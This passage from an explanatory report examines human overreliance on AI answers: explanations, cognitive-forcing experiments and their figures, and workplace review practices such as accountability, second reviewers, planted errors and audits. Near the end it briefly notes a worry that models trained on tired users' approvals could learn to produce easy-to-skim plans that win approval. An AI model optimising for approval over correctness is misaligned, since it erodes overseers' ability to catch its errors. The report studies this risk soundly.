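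A good explanation of why an answer is right may also have little to do with how the model produced it. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), examines highlighted words, written reasons and step-by-step reasoning. Sun distinguishes between whether an explanation makes sense to people, whether it helps them reach their goal, and whether it reflects the model's computation. An explanation can make sense and still give people unjustified confidence, so a company shouldn't judge its explanations by asking users whether they found them clear.

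In five studies with 731 people cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A worked calculation may be easy enough to check because the reader can follow each line. A paragraph about a drug's side effects usually isn't, because the reader would have to look up each claim.

### Making people think first

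A designer can also interrupt people before they accept an answer, which researchers call "cognitive forcing". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) analyzed results from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, choose an ingredient first, or wait 30 seconds. These extra steps reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient. The middle column can be calculated from the other two because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

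| | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | about 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | about 72% | 56% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 27% | about 67% | 57% |

The forcing steps made people much better at handling wrong suggestions but apparently made them use fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. By these figures, forcing raises accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by nearly three points. These estimates are rough because a one-point change in either overall accuracy figure would move the threshold by about five points. Forcing may still be worthwhile with a very accurate AI if the AI's errors do much more harm than its right answers do good.

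The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoyed thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who found both the right ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Participants rated the versions with forcing steps as more complex, but didn't find the task significantly more demanding.

The indirect answers that Bo and colleagues tested are also a form of forcing, because people had to work out the conclusion themselves. On the law school questions, indirect answers cut reliance on bad advice from 56% to 37% and on good advice from 66% to 58%, although the second drop could be due to chance. When people had to estimate quantities, the share who moved at all toward good advice fell from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long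 on the advice as people who saw the full answer.

Cognitive forcing may be most useful before an AI starts a long task, when a mistake in its plan could affect everything that follows. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three with planted errors. Some people first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

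People who examined the assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered only the what-if questions accepted it most often. But neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. The paper's abstract says the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which readers could easily mistake for proof that they worked better than no questions. Another analysis in the paper ranks the groups in the opposite order and also reverses which tasks people did worst on, so a coding mistake may have caused the discrepancy. Participants rated the two sets of questions together as the most helpful, although the combination wasn't detectably better at preventing overreliance.

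Forcing has also failed in more specialized work. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing didn't reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients might become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing has sometimes made automation bias worse, and connects this effect with "alert fatigue" among doctors. People who use AI every day might learn to click through forcing questions as quickly as they do other pop-ups.

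A gentler alternative is to show people how much they are relying on the AI. Welzel and Vincent built a writing program that displays how closely a person's text matches the AI's suggestions. It seemed to make users more aware of what they were reusing, but only four people tried it, and the study didn't measure whether they made fewer mistakes.

### Reviewing AI work in an organization

Employers can change things that a chatbot's designer can't, such as deadlines and who has to approve a document. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose many such changes in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They base their proposals on research into automation and attention, but don't report testing the full set in a workplace. The closest real-world evidence covers only parts of the problem.

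Making a named person responsible for checking AI work may encourage them to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But lawyers are already personally responsible for what they file, and some still submit invented cases. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers need enough expertise to judge the work and shouldn't benefit from approving it. For example, a salesperson whose bonus depends on sending a proposal today shouldn't be the one to check it.

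Reviewers also need time. A manager who allows ten minutes for the kind of work that took OpenAI's graders nearly two hours to assess will probably get a much more superficial check. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or don't get longer when the work is more complex. They acknowledge that this is a form of surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure. A reviewer could, for example, leave a document open without reading it. Breaks, rotation and shorter shifts address fatigue more directly, but they require more staff time.

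A second reviewer can help if they catch errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, 9% get past both, compared with 30% for one reviewer. If the second reviewer catches just 30% of the errors the first one missed, 21% still get through. People may also check less carefully when they know a colleague has already looked. Most of the peer reviewers surveyed in *GhostCite* said they didn't check references thoroughly, so several people could review a manuscript without any of them checking its references thoroughly. An employer could avoid this by giving each reviewer a different job, such as checking the sources or the calculations.

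Reviewers rarely find out what they missed. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in AI work and using the results to decide when a reviewer needs a break or more training. Shaw and Nave's experiment gives the idea some support, since pay and immediate feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers people rejected. A manager would need to plant many errors to learn much about one person. If a reviewer caught 14 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 48% and 85%. Someone would also have to remove every planted error before the work reached a client.

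Audits of past decisions avoid that danger. An employer could have an expert recheck a random sample of approved work and show the reviewers any errors they had missed. Feedback would come more slowly, but the audit would measure how often reviewers miss real mistakes.

### Who should carry the burden?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI companies and employers must do much more, because people can't stay vigilant just by trying. Someone using an agent has to do their own work while also judging the agent's plan and approving its actions. As the agent improves, they intervene less and get less practice, so they are less prepared to take over when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" among machine operators in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that companies may train future models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever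 plans are easy to skim, the models could learn to produce such plans. Ibrahim and colleagues also trace overreliance partly to design, including interfaces that never slow people down and models that can't reliably express uncertainty.

One argument for teaching users is that they use more than one product. A person may have one chatbot at work and another on their phone, and receive text from a third in a colleague's email, without the original confidence labels or links. Knowing that rare facts need checking helps in all three situations.

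Companies also have commercial reasons to make their products feel easy and confident. Participants in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues rated high-confidence advice 2.48 out of 4 for usefulness on average, compared with 1.87 for low-confidence advice. A company whose chatbot expressed more doubt might lose customers to a rival, even if its users made better decisions, so companies may take a long time to solve the problem.

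Others may object that people will adapt to AI by themselves, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions as it carries out a plan. That is a good answer for agents, but it is less convincing for someone asking a chatbot a factual question, which is much closer to using a search engine.

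Mitchell and colleagues are right that individual users can't take on most of the responsibility for preventing overreliance, because they lack the information and often the time. Only the AI company can build in links, show what an agent actually did or estimate the model's confidence from its internal calculations, and only an employer can extend a work deadline. But the design changes tested so far leave many errors for users to catch, and a chatbot often has no information about what someone will do with its answer. For example, a user who asks about a drug dose might be writing a school essay or treating a sick child.

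Employers also have much more influence than individuals over how AI companies design their products. A hospital buying thousands of subscriptions can ask for links to sources and complete records of what agents did, and choose another supplier if it doesn't get them.
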